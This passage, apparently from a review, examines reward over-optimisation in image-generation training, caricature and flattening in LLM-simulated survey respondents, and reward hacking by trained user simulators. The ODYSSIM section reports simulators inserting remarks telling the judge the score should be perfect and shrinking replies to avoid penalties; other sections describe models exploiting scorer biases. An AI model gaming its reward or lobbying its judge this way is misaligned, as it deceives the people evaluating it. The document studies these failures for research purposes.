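ArtifactReward, the most accurate scorer in the table, is Hong and colleagues' proposed remedy. It asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, then compares the probabilities of the two possible answers:

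$$R_{\text{artifact}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

The researchers found the wording of the question by automatic prompt search. The search started from a one-line question, collected images that the scorer had misjudged, revised the wording in response to those errors and kept the best versions. An optimised version directs the model to look for faults such as irregular lighting and badly blended objects, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The method needs only about 200 labelled images. But ArtifactReward had an advantage in the paired test because, unlike the other scorers, it was tuned for this distinction.

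Hong and colleagues then retrained Janus-Pro with ArtifactReward added to each of the original rewards. They evaluated the results on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o scores each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The overall score gives these weights of 70%, 20% and 10%. For the version of Janus-Pro with 7 billion parameters, Hong and colleagues report:

| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic | Overall |
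|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| ORM | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
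| HPS + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in every case, while consistency changed much less. It also lowered the aesthetic score whenever HPS was part of the reward. Hong and colleagues consider this drop an expected trade-off for less exaggerated colour.

Only HPS training left the 7-billion-parameter model with a lower overall score than it had before training. ORM and the combined reward improved it, even without ArtifactReward. The 1-billion-parameter version rose from 0.28 to between 0.33 and 0.38 under all four original rewards. Its realism score rose too. A weak model may have enough room to improve that its real gains outweigh the harm from the scorer's mistakes. A fall in some other metrics is therefore not enough to show that training made a model worse overall.

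On a second benchmark, which uses two fine-tuned models as judges instead of GPT-4o, the larger model scored 0.981 before training and 0.956 after HPS training. Adding ArtifactReward raised the score only to 0.973.

### Training on one score and measuring the others

In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained it on one reward at a time, using either Flow-GRPO or their own algorithm, DiffusionNFT. DiffusionNFT uses the reward to divide the model's images into better and worse ones, then trains the model towards the better ones and away from the worse. The table shows some of their scores, with text accuracy measured by a text-recognition program.

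| Trained on | Algorithm | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, without guidance | – | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | −0.58 |
| Nothing, with guidance | – | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.85 |
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 0.97 | 0.30 | 21.78 | 0.74 |
| GenEval | DiffusionNFT | 0.98 | 0.36 | 21.92 | 0.68 |
| Text accuracy | Flow-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.96 | 21.94 | 0.31 |
| Text accuracy | DiffusionNFT | 0.54 | 0.97 | 21.63 | 0.37 |
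| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 0.54 | 0.60 | 23.62 | 1.17 |
| PickScore | DiffusionNFT | 0.53 | 0.64 | 24.03 | 1.29 |

Whether training did any damage depends on the baseline. All six runs started from the model without classifier-free guidance, and training on GenEval or PickScore improved on that model's scores throughout the table. But people normally use this model with guidance, and the trained models did worse than the guided model on some measures. Text accuracy was 0.59 for the guided model, compared with 0.30 after training on GenEval with Flow-GRPO and 0.36 with DiffusionNFT. The guided model's GenEval score was 0.63, compared with just over 0.5 after training on PickScore.

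The damage is clearer for the models trained on text accuracy. They generalised so poorly that Zheng and colleagues turned guidance back on to measure the models' other scores, which should therefore be compared with the guided baseline. ImageReward fell from 0.85 in that baseline to below 0.4 with both algorithms.

Such losses are avoidable. The official Flow-GRPO model for GenEval, which its developers trained with guidance, scored 0.95 on GenEval and 0.66 on text accuracy, beating the guided baseline on both. Zheng and colleagues also trained one model on five rewards in stages. Without guidance, it reached 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on text accuracy. It also improved on three scores not used in training, including ImageReward, which rose to 1.49. However, ImageReward learned from the same kind of human comparisons as two of the training rewards, PickScore and HPS. If the three share a bias,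 a model could raise its ImageReward score by exploiting that bias in the training rewards.

Optimising several rewards also makes it harder to decide when a score is high enough. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) sampled 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest attainable reward varied between prompts. A target that is easy to reach for one prompt may be reachable for another only by exploiting the scorer.

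### When images converge on one look

These measurements all score images one at a time, so none of them would reveal a loss of variety. The scorer's biases also carry over from prompt to prompt. If it gives slightly higher scores to bright, glossy pictures, training can make portraits, landscapes and still lifes all bright and glossy, even when the prompt specifies a different style.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, call this preference mode collapse. They define it as a form of reward hacking in which a model converges on a narrow range of high-scoring outputs, such as images in a single style or with constant over-exposure. Their benchmark, DivGenBench, measures it with 800 prompts in each of four categories:

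- **Faces.** The prompts ask for portraits of people of various ages, ethnicities and genders, with features such as arched eyebrows. A face-recognition network turns each portrait into an embedding, and the score is the average cosine similarity between pairs. A lower score means more variety.
- **Style.** The prompts name 27 art styles. For each generated picture, a program finds the most similar work in a collection of real art. The score estimates how much of the collection would eventually turn up as a match, relative to the same estimate for a separate set of real works.
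- **Layout.** The prompts ask for a number of objects, such as three boats on a white background. A detector locates the objects in several images for the same prompt, and the score is one minus the average overlap between their positions.
- **Tone.** The prompts ask for different levels of brightness, contrast and saturation. The score adds up the standard deviations of the three properties across the images.

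For faces, style and tone, the benchmark compares images from different prompts, so it measures faithfulness as well as variety. For example, a model that always produces bright pictures loses tonal range and also fails to follow prompts for dim lighting. The layout score is closer to a pure diversity measure, but it counts a difference in the number of objects as a difference in layout, so drawing the wrong number of objects can raise the score.

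Chen, Hu and colleagues trained an image model called FLUX on HPS with three existing methods and with their own, D²-Align:

| Model | HPS | GenEval | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
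| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.623 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

The two methods that raised HPS most also lost the most variety. Flow-GRPO cut style coverage by about three quarters and tonal variety by more than half, and its GenEval score also fell. Adding CLIPScore as a second reward reduced Flow-GRPO's loss of variety, but its style coverage was still only 0.133.

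Twenty people also compared images from all five models and chose the one that best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose FLUX without preference training 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. Their choices are stronger evidence of a real loss than the automatic scores alone, because these evaluators had no part in training the models. Preference training made the images less popular on this measure, even though its reward was meant to predict what people like.

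### Correcting the scorer's bias

D²-Align tries to correct the reward itself. HPS, like CLIPScore, compares an image embedding with a prompt embedding. Chen, Hu and colleagues noticed that it overrated glossy pictures, and that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt it received lowered those pictures' scores. Their method replaces hand-picked words with a learned vector $b$, which shifts the prompt embedding $e$ in two opposite directions:

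$$e_+ = \text{normalise}(e + b), \qquad e_- = \text{normalise}(e - b)$$

The scorer then compares the image with a new prompt embedding:

$$\tilde{e} = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-)$$

At $\omega = 1$ this is $e_+$. The researchers use $\omega = 1.5$, which goes beyond $e_+$ in the same direction, much as guidance does with images.

Training has two stages. The first trains $b$ for 3,000 steps to maximise the corrected score of the image model's own images, with the image model fixed. The second trains the image model on the corrected score for 20 steps, with $b$ fixed.

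The researchers interpret $b$ as a correction for the scorer's biases. But the first stage contains no human judgments and no examples of over-glossy images to penalise. It only makes the untrained model's images score highly. The correction may therefore work partly by favouring the kind of images the model already produces, which would make it resemble a KL penalty.

In the main comparison, D²-Align kept or improved variety in all four categories, and 20 evaluators choosing among the five models' images preferred D²-Align's overall 48.2% of the time. However, it trained the image model for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. SRPO also trained for 20 steps and kept much of the original variety, though it did not raise HPS. The algorithms differ in how much each step changes the model, so we can't tell from the step counts alone whether D²-Align benefited from shorter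 training.

A further experiment avoided most of this problem by running DanceGRPO with its usual settings but with the corrected reward. Style coverage rose from 0.130 to 0.205, tonal variety from 0.259 to 0.437 and GenEval from 0.522 to 0.641. Variety was slightly higher than in untrained FLUX in all four categories. However, the HPS score fell from 0.361 to 0.319, close to untrained FLUX's 0.310.

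The correction removed both the collapse and most of the gain in HPS. If that gain came mainly from exploiting the scorer's bias towards glossy images, losing it matters little. But the corrected reward may have preserved variety by changing the model less, whether or not it fixed the bias. Comparing the two rewards at the same KL divergence from the original model would help to separate these explanations.

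## Caricature in simulated people

Researchers and companies increasingly ask language models to answer questions as a member of a particular group would. The prompt describes a persona, such as a 45-year-old conservative with a bachelor's degree, and the model answers a survey question or writes a comment in that role. Repeating this with many personas gives a simulated sample of the public within minutes. Some results are impressive. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects across 70 experiments on Americans, after a correction for measurement error.

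That test concerned averages. Whether individual answers resemble those of real people is harder to judge, because an answer can fit a reader's idea of a group without being typical of the group. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, point out that people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little experience of, so readers may find a caricature more convincing than a faithful imitation.

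### Measuring caricature in free text

The name CoMPosT comes from the four things that define a simulation: context, model, persona and topic. Cheng and colleagues count a simulation as a caricature if the persona makes a detectable difference to the text and its characteristics crowd out the topic. Their measure works as follows:

1. **Generate the defaults.** Suppose the simulation is a nonbinary person's forum comments on health. The model writes 100 of these, plus two sets for comparison. The "default-persona" set comes from a prompt about a "person" commenting on health. The "default-topic" set comes from a prompt about a nonbinary person commenting, with no topic named.
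2. **Test for individuation.** A random forest, a standard type of classifier, learns to distinguish the simulation from the default-persona comments by their embeddings. It trains on 80% of the comments and its accuracy on the rest is the individuation score. An accuracy near 50% means that the persona made no detectable difference, so the simulation can't be a caricature.
3. **Build the persona-topic axis.** A statistical test finds the words that are unusually common in the default-topic comments and those that are unusually common in the default-persona comments. Each word gets the average embedding of the sentences that contain it. Subtracting the average for the topic words from the average for the persona words gives a direction that runs from "about health" to "about being nonbinary".
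4. **Score the exaggeration.** The cosine similarity between a comment's embedding and this axis shows how far the comment leans towards the persona. The final score compares the simulation's average with the averages of the two defaults.

$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{c_{\text{simulation}} - c_{\text{default persona}}}{c_{\text{default topic}} - c_{\text{default persona}}}$$

Suppose the average cosine is 0.10 for comments only about health, 0.50 for comments only about the persona, and 0.30 for the simulation. The score is then (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.5, so the simulation lies halfway between the two. A score of 0 means that the simulated comments lean no further towards the persona than the health-only comments do, and a score of 1 means that they lean as far towards it as if no topic had been given.

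The model generates all three sets of text, and the measure includes no data on how often real nonbinary people mention their gender when they discuss health. A high score therefore shows that the persona has displaced the topic compared with the model's other text, but only suggests that real people would write differently.

Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to GPT-4 with 15 personas, in simulated forum comments and interviews. The classifier could distinguish every persona from the default, with over 95% accuracy in the interviews, so it was mainly the exaggeration score that separated good simulations from bad. In the forum comments, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. In the interviews, 80-year-olds replaced Black personas in the top five. Men and women had the lowest scores.

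Broad, uncontroversial topics produced the most caricature, especially health. On the topic of "computers and electronics", GPT-4 wrote about computers when simulating a generic person but about identity when simulating a nonbinary person. Narrower topics produced less caricature, probably because they gave the model something more specific to write about.

A low exaggeration score does not rule out stereotypes. When given no topic, GPT-4's simulated woman wrote about how pleased she was with her new vacuum cleaner. Other simulated women's comments also contained gender stereotypes but scored low on exaggeration.

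These results describe one model from 2023, but in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in five newer open models. They counted the words that set each group's self-descriptions apart and measured how much the descriptions varied. Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas generally had the most distinctive words and the least variety. Although every prompt was in English, the models also wrote up to 10.5% of their Hispanic personas' texts in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for other ethnic groups.

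Presenting the persona in the prompt through interview questions, or through a name such as "Ms. Garcia", led to less stereotyping than stating the group outright. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) placed simulated people in a social network and found that detailed persona instructions, more than demographic labels alone, drove the network towards polarisation.

### Comparing models with real respondents

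Survey data can provide the human comparison that CoMPosT lacks. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes, and the World Values Survey, with respondents from 63 countries. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model received the demographic profiles of about 100 respondents per question and either predicted each person's answer or gave a probability for every possible answer.

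The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in answers a demographic attribute explains. This share, called eta-squared, is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variance between group averages}}{\text{total variance}}.$$

It is 0 if all groups have the same average answer, and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer but the groups differ. The stereotyping index is the model's share minus the human share:

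$$\Delta\eta^2 = \eta^2_{\text{model}} - \eta^2_{\text{human}}$$

One question was whether it is better for the man to work outside the home and the woman to look after the family. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' answers, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For a question about confidence in banks, the share was 1.5% among real people and up to about 67% in the models. The larger model in each family did no better on this measure than the smaller one.

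These are extreme cases. The median index for each model and survey, excluding runs with many invalid outputs, was between 3 and 14 percentage points. Some of that may come from small samples, which inflate eta-squared. If 100 people fall into seven political groups and politics has no bearing on their answers, it will still appear to explain about 6% of the variation. The models' figures come from samples of roughly this size, whereas the human figures come from the full surveys, where the inflation is negligible.

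A model instructed to predict one person's answer can also appear to stereotype people when it is only guessing well. Suppose 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals agree with a statement, and the two groups are the same size. Politics then explains only 1% of the variation in their answers. But the best guess is "agree" for every conservative and "disagree" for every liberal, so politics explains 100% of the variation in the best guesses.

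Asking for probabilities avoids this problem, since the model can answer "55%". The median index with that prompt still ranged from 3 to 10 percentage points in the runs with reliable outputs, and for Claude Sonnet on the American survey it was higher than with single answers. Forced guesses therefore don't fully explain why the models overstate the importance of demographics, although they may have contributed to the most extreme figures.

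### Flattened or exaggerated?

Many other studies appear to find the opposite problem, that simulated people are too alike. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, argue that language models tend to act as an "average persona". They reviewed 21 studies, 14 of which compared their simulations with human data. Nine of the 14 checked the variance, and seven of those nine found too little.

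Anthis and colleagues give the example of a game in which each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus a bonus of 20 for choosing exactly one less than the opponent. People's choices varied widely, with a median of 17, but language models almost always chose 19 or 20. In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) tested simulated answers against Turkish data from the World Values Survey and found that their standard deviation was only 0.40 to 0.56 times that of the human answers.

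Groups can be too far apart in a population that varies too little overall. For an answer $Y$ and a group $G$, the total variance is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid G]\big)}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(Y \mid G)\big]}_{\text{within groups}}$$

The following example starts with a question where politics explains 10% of the variance in real people's answers. The total variance is set to 10 for convenience.

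| Population | Between groups | Within groups | Total | Share explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10% |
| Simulation with 45% less spread within groups | 1 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 27% |
| The same simulation with twice the gaps between groups | 4 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 60% |

The reduction of 45% is realistic. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) cites replications of human studies in which standard deviations within groups were 44.8% too low for GPT-4 and 51.8% too low for Claude. In the second row, that reduction alone raises the explained share from 10% to 27%, even though every group's average is correct. The stereotyping index can therefore be high when a model has lost variety within groups but has not exaggerated the differences between them.

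In the third row, the gaps between groups are also twice their real size, which quadruples the variance between groups. The groups are now caricatures, but the population as a whole still varies less than the real one. A researcher would have to measure both the total variance and the gaps between groups to detect both the flattening and the exaggeration.

Separate measurements of variation within groups and distance between groups suggest that both problems often occur together. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and asked 55 questions. Answers varied too little within groups in six models, and the distances between groups were too large in five. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that the median gap between groups in Claude Sonnet's answers was 2.3 times the real gap on the American survey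 and 2.5 times on the international one. Small samples and forced guesses also inflate these ratios, but some gaps are too large for sampling noise to explain. When asked whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet's simulated respondents differed by 74.

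Models may still be right about which group scores higher. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered study of 22 questions, found that simulated respondents agreed with one another more than real people did, but predicted the direction of group differences for three of the four demographic attributes tested. Fine-tuning on an earlier round of the survey helped predict which questions would divide people most, but the model still underestimated their disagreement.

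Exaggeration also depends on the task. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each. On 131 moral scenarios, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. The researchers had no human answers to the same scenarios, so the share for real people is unknown, but the models clearly did not divide these personas along political lines. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT's word associations were more alike within groups than people's were. As with people, they were almost as alike between groups as within them.

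### Why accuracy and variety can both mislead

A model can predict individuals better while making the simulated population less realistic. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, adding a demographic profile raised the correlation between the models' answers and each person's own answers in five of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, where it rose from 0.584 to 0.613. In a realistic simulation, the model's answers should be closer than the person's own to the typical answers of that person's group about half the time. But GPT-5.1's answers were closer for 81% of people, and Qwen2.5-72B's for 83%.

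When a model knows little about someone beyond a profile, the group's typical answer is a sensible guess, and a score for individual accuracy rewards it. But adding these guesses together can exaggerate how common that answer is. Özkan used survey respondents' values to predict how they had voted in a past election. The largest party's share was 42.6% in reality and 88.0% in the simulation. Supporters of different parties often held similar values, so the survey gave the model little basis for predicting a vote for any other party.

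Adding variety is not enough to correct this. When Özkan asked for the distribution of the whole population's answers instead of simulating people one by one, the standard deviation was too high, at 1.26 to 1.37 times the human figure. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, left the standard deviation at about half the human figure. Giving the personas backstories lowered it to between 0.20 and 0.37 times that figure.

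Zhong and colleagues had more success when they replaced the profile with a conversation from which the model could infer the person's background. On average, the share of people whose simulated answers were closer to the group's typical answers than their real answers were fell from 66% to 44%. However, for most models the correlation between simulated and real answers also fell slightly, so moving away from the stereotype did not necessarily bring the simulation closer to the individual.

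The variance split shows why a diversity score for the whole population would be risky here. The simulation in the table's second row could match real people's total variance of 10 by widening the gaps between groups to 2.7 times their real size. Politics would then explain 73% of the variation instead of 10%. A diversity reward would need to measure variation within groups to avoid rewarding caricature.

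### From prompting to training

Most of this evidence comes from prompting alone, so it can't show that optimising a persona score causes caricature. Anthis and colleagues suggest other explanations. A prompt that names a group may lead the model to draw on text about race or gender as well as text by members of the group. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and give answers that people rate highly, may also teach it to guess what a user who mentions a group wants to read.

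There is some evidence that general training reduces variety. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predicted the distribution of human answers in 20 datasets, and compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning improved predictions by up to 40 points out of 100 on questions where people largely agree, but made them worse where people are most divided. In a statistical analysis, the tuned models' more concentrated predictions accounted for part of the harm. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of training, because the original models' predictions were read from the probabilities of the answer options, whereas the tuned models stated theirs in words. The training was also for general helpfulness, with no reward for matching a persona.

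Xiao and colleagues come closer to answering the question with a personality questionnaire. They assigned each persona a low, neutral or high level of each trait and scored faithfulness by the rank correlation between the assigned level and the questionnaire result. In every model that scored above 0.9, the average difference between the high and low personas was between 7.7 and 13.7 times the standard deviation within those groups. Selecting people for a trait guarantees a much larger gap than the 0.1 to 0.5 between real demographic groups, which Xiao and colleagues use for comparison. If "high" and "low" mean the top and bottom thirds of a normally distributed trait, the expected difference is about 4.1. The models still exceed that, and a rank correlation does not penalise them for it, because pushing both groups to the ends of the scale keeps them in the right order.

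These gaps were smaller after role-play training. The difference was 13.7 in Qwen3-32B and 11.0 in HER-32B, a role-play model that its developers built from Qwen3-32B with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. A model that Xiao and colleagues trained to approximate the supervised stage alone had a difference of 9.6, so reinforcement learning may have widened the gaps again. The simulated population covered less of the range of real people's answers after each stage, with coverage falling from 0.64 to 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning and to 0.38 after reinforcement learning.

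Training with a reward for persona faithfulness would often start from a model that already exaggerates when prompted. If the judge scores the most recognisable answers highest, the tilt described earlier would make the model exaggerate more.

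## Training language models to stay in character and sound human

Developers already use rewards of this kind, mainly to train user simulators, which play the customer, student or patient in a conversation so that developers can test or train a chatbot without recruiting people. Prompting a strong chatbot to play the user is easier but can give misleading results. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found that a customer-service agent completed 63.6% of its tasks with real users, but more than 82% when leading chatbots played the users.

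Training needs a signal for how well the simulator imitates a person. The main options are a judge's score for consistency with the persona, similarity to a real person's reply, and a discriminator's classification of the text as simulated or human. A model can score well on any of them without becoming a better imitation. The result can be a caricature, but some simulators became bland instead.

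### Consistency with the profile

Prompted simulators tend to drift out of character. A model playing a depressed patient may turn cheerful after a few turns, partly because chatbot training favours an upbeat manner. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, measured this drift with a language model as the judge. The judge compares two pieces of text and gives 1 if they are consistent and 0 if they are not. The researchers built three scores from these verdicts:

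- **Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of the character's lines that fit its profile.
- **Line-to-line consistency** is the share of lines, after the first, that contradict no earlier line.
- **Question-and-answer consistency** relies on questions about the profile, such as whether the patient enjoys crowds. After each turn, a model answers them from the conversation so far, and the score is the share of answers that match the profile.

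They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to play a patient, a student and a chat partner, with prompt-to-line consistency as the reward for each line. They used Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method related to GRPO that includes a critic. The consistency score rose by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 20.6% in lessons and 37.6% in therapy sessions, and it stayed high in longer conversations. The untrained model had averaged between 0.62 and 0.82 on the three tasks, so these gains imply scores of about 0.9 or higher, close to the maximum of 1. A small human evaluation of the new dialogues supported the improvement.

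However, a high score does not distinguish a stable character from one that keeps restating its profile. Suppose a patient's profile mentions depression, a lost job and a habit of avoiding friends. One simulator might repeat these facts in every reply, while another describes a sleepless night and a phone call the patient couldn't face answering. The judge can pass every line of both, so both score 1. A third patient, who becomes slightly more hopeful after good advice, may score lower. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes.

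The other two scores don't solve this. Line-to-line consistency doesn't penalise repetition, because a repeated line never contradicts itself. Question-and-answer consistency may even reward it, because a patient who recites the whole profile in the first line makes every answer available.

Like other pass/fail rewards, the judge's verdict limits the pressure to exaggerate. But judges make mistakes, and stating the profile outright is a safe way to pass. Human ratings of consistency wouldn't expose this habit either, because a character who keeps repeating their profile is consistent. A better check would compare how often simulated and real people mention facts like those in the profile, or test whether the persona crowds out the topic, as CoMPosT does.

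*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with real users who bring a task to a chatbot. In 33% of their messages, real users only repeated information they had already given, so a realistic simulator should sometimes do the same. The figure was 45% for GPT-5.6-Sol, a chatbot prompted to play the user, and 33% for UserLM-2.0, the simulator that Gul and colleagues trained.

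Their reward also discourages the simulator from restating the task description. Copying it word for word sets the reward for the whole conversation to zero. Paraphrasing it adds little reward, because the simulator gets a vaguer description than the one the judge uses to check which details came up.

### Appeals to the judge and empty replies

In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found simulators exploiting their judges during training. They used reinforcement learning on 23 tests of simulated human behaviour and monitored the outputs as well as the rewards. In Sotopia, a social role-play test, a judge scores each conversation on several dimensions. The model began to insert remarks aimed at the judge into the dialogue, such as a claim that the relationship score should be perfect. A second language model detected this kind of hacking at a rate of roughly 20% to 25%. When the researchers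 penalised the remarks it detected, the rate fell to nearly zero. Because the same detector supplied the penalty, the low rate does not rule out appeals too subtle for it to detect.

In two other tests, Humanual and Coser, the judge subtracted points for each mistake, so the safest reply contained almost nothing to check. In Humanual, replies shrank to phrases such as "I'm okay" and "I'm fine". These are the opposite of caricature, but most would pass a consistency check too.

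Zhou and colleagues replaced the mistake count with a scoring rubric. For Humanual, they also rewarded replies for matching the length and wording of the real ones. The replies stopped collapsing and their lengths became more realistic. But because length was part of the reward, the more realistic lengths are not independent evidence that the replies themselves were realistic.

The choice of judge may also have affected the final results. Zhou and colleagues merged their trained models into one, Osim-8B, and tested it with the same judge configuration used in training. On the hard version of Sotopia, it scored 49.2, compared with 27.7 for the standard Qwen3-8B. Phan and colleagues later ran the same suite of tests, and on its social-skills part Osim-8B scored lower than Qwen3-8B, with 39.1 against 58.7. Over-optimisation for one judge could produce such a reversal. However, leading chatbots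 scored about twice as high in the second evaluation as in the first, so the scoring must have differed, and the comparison is only suggestive.

### Similarity to a real reply

Another approach rewards the model for writing what a person in a real conversation wrote next. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, a judge scores how well the generated reply captures the content of the real one and deducts points for unsupported material.

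A long reply can score well here by covering many things the person might have said. This is probably why GPT-5's replies to Reddit threads had high similarity scores, although their length made them sound less like the real users. The penalty for unsupported material only partly discourages this. A deeper problem is that the same person could have given many other replies, so a reward for matching the one on record can favour the safest guess, much as individual accuracy did with survey answers.

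Wang and colleagues therefore tried a reward based on the Turing test. The judge sees the user's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one generated. It gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real reply seems much more likely to be the user's, to 7, if the generated one does. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

The cap at 5 is there because, in early experiments, models learned to seem more human to the judge than the real people did.

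The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with each reward, starting from the same fine-tuned model, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to evaluate the results. By Claude's evaluation, the similarity reward made replies closer in content to the real ones, but not significantly harder to distinguish from the user's own. The Turing reward made replies harder to distinguish and did as well as the similarity reward on content.

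People's judgments were less clear-cut. Wang and colleagues asked 360 participants to pick the real user's reply from each pair. The table shows how often they picked the model's reply instead, so 50% means they could not tell the two apart.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

The Turing reward did best on chat. On Reddit, the two rewards did not differ significantly, and the similarity reward raised the figure by 11 points over fine-tuning alone. Matching content can evidently help a reply pass as human in some settings.

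The 57% is also higher than the 50% that a perfect imitation would score. Participants took the model for the real user more often than they recognised the user. The reward allows this because it keeps rising up to a score of 5, although a 4 already means that the judge cannot choose between the replies. The model can therefore earn more reward by showing more of the traits that a judge takes for human than people themselves show.

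### Discriminators, trained once or repeatedly

A discriminator is a classifier trained to distinguish real conversations from simulated ones. It can detect regular differences that would be hard to write into a judge's instructions, such as how quickly people reveal what they want. The reward is high when the discriminator classifies a simulated conversation as real. A simulator can therefore get a high reward by producing a pattern that this particular discriminator misclassifies, even if the conversation isn't realistic.

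Gul and colleagues saw this happen when they trained the discriminator once and left it unchanged. Within 75 steps, the simulator had maximised the reward by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. For UserLM-2.0, they therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps. Half of its training data came from the latest 25 steps, so it could learn to recognise the simulator's newest behaviours. The other half came from earlier in training, which should make the simulator less likely to return to old ones.

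They evaluated the results with three other discriminators: one trained afresh for each simulator, one covering all the simulators, and Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. The table gives each discriminator's average score for how human the text seemed, out of 100, and the percentage of conversations that scored at least 50 on one or more of the three.

| Training | New discriminator | General discriminator | Pangram | Passed at least one |
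|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on real users' messages | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 68.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning with: | | | | |
| No naturalness reward | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 | 42.0% |
| Discriminator trained once | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 11.3% |
| Prompted judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 13.1 | 14.0% |
| Prompted judge, comparing with a real conversation | 1.0 | 4.9 | 23.1 | 24.5% |
| Retrained discriminator | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 | 71.8% |

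Using a discriminator trained only once to reward naturalness worked far worse than using no naturalness reward. The reward pushed the simulator towards outputs that the discriminator wrongly judged natural, and the simulator settled on a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts. When there was no such reward, the simulator became less natural only as a side effect of learning to convey its task.

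The retrained discriminator prevented most of this damage. But only Pangram scored the finished simulator higher than the model before reinforcement learning, and the other two scored it lower. The pass rate doesn't show this because fooling any one of the three is enough to pass. Retraining the discriminator mostly preserved the naturalness the model had learned from real users, while reinforcement learning made the model better at conveying its task.

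Prompted judges also did badly in this experiment, although Wang and colleagues used one successfully. Their judge assessed single replies using the user's earlier messages, and they added a penalty for unrealistic length. The two studies also used different evaluators. A trained discriminator can detect regularities that a human reader overlooks, so text that fools people in a Turing test might not fool a discriminator.

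### Behaviour at the right moment

Many traits should show only some of the time. An impatient customer, for example, is not impatient in every sentence. A score for whether a trait appears cannot capture this, so Phan and colleagues score the timing of a behaviour separately from its presence.

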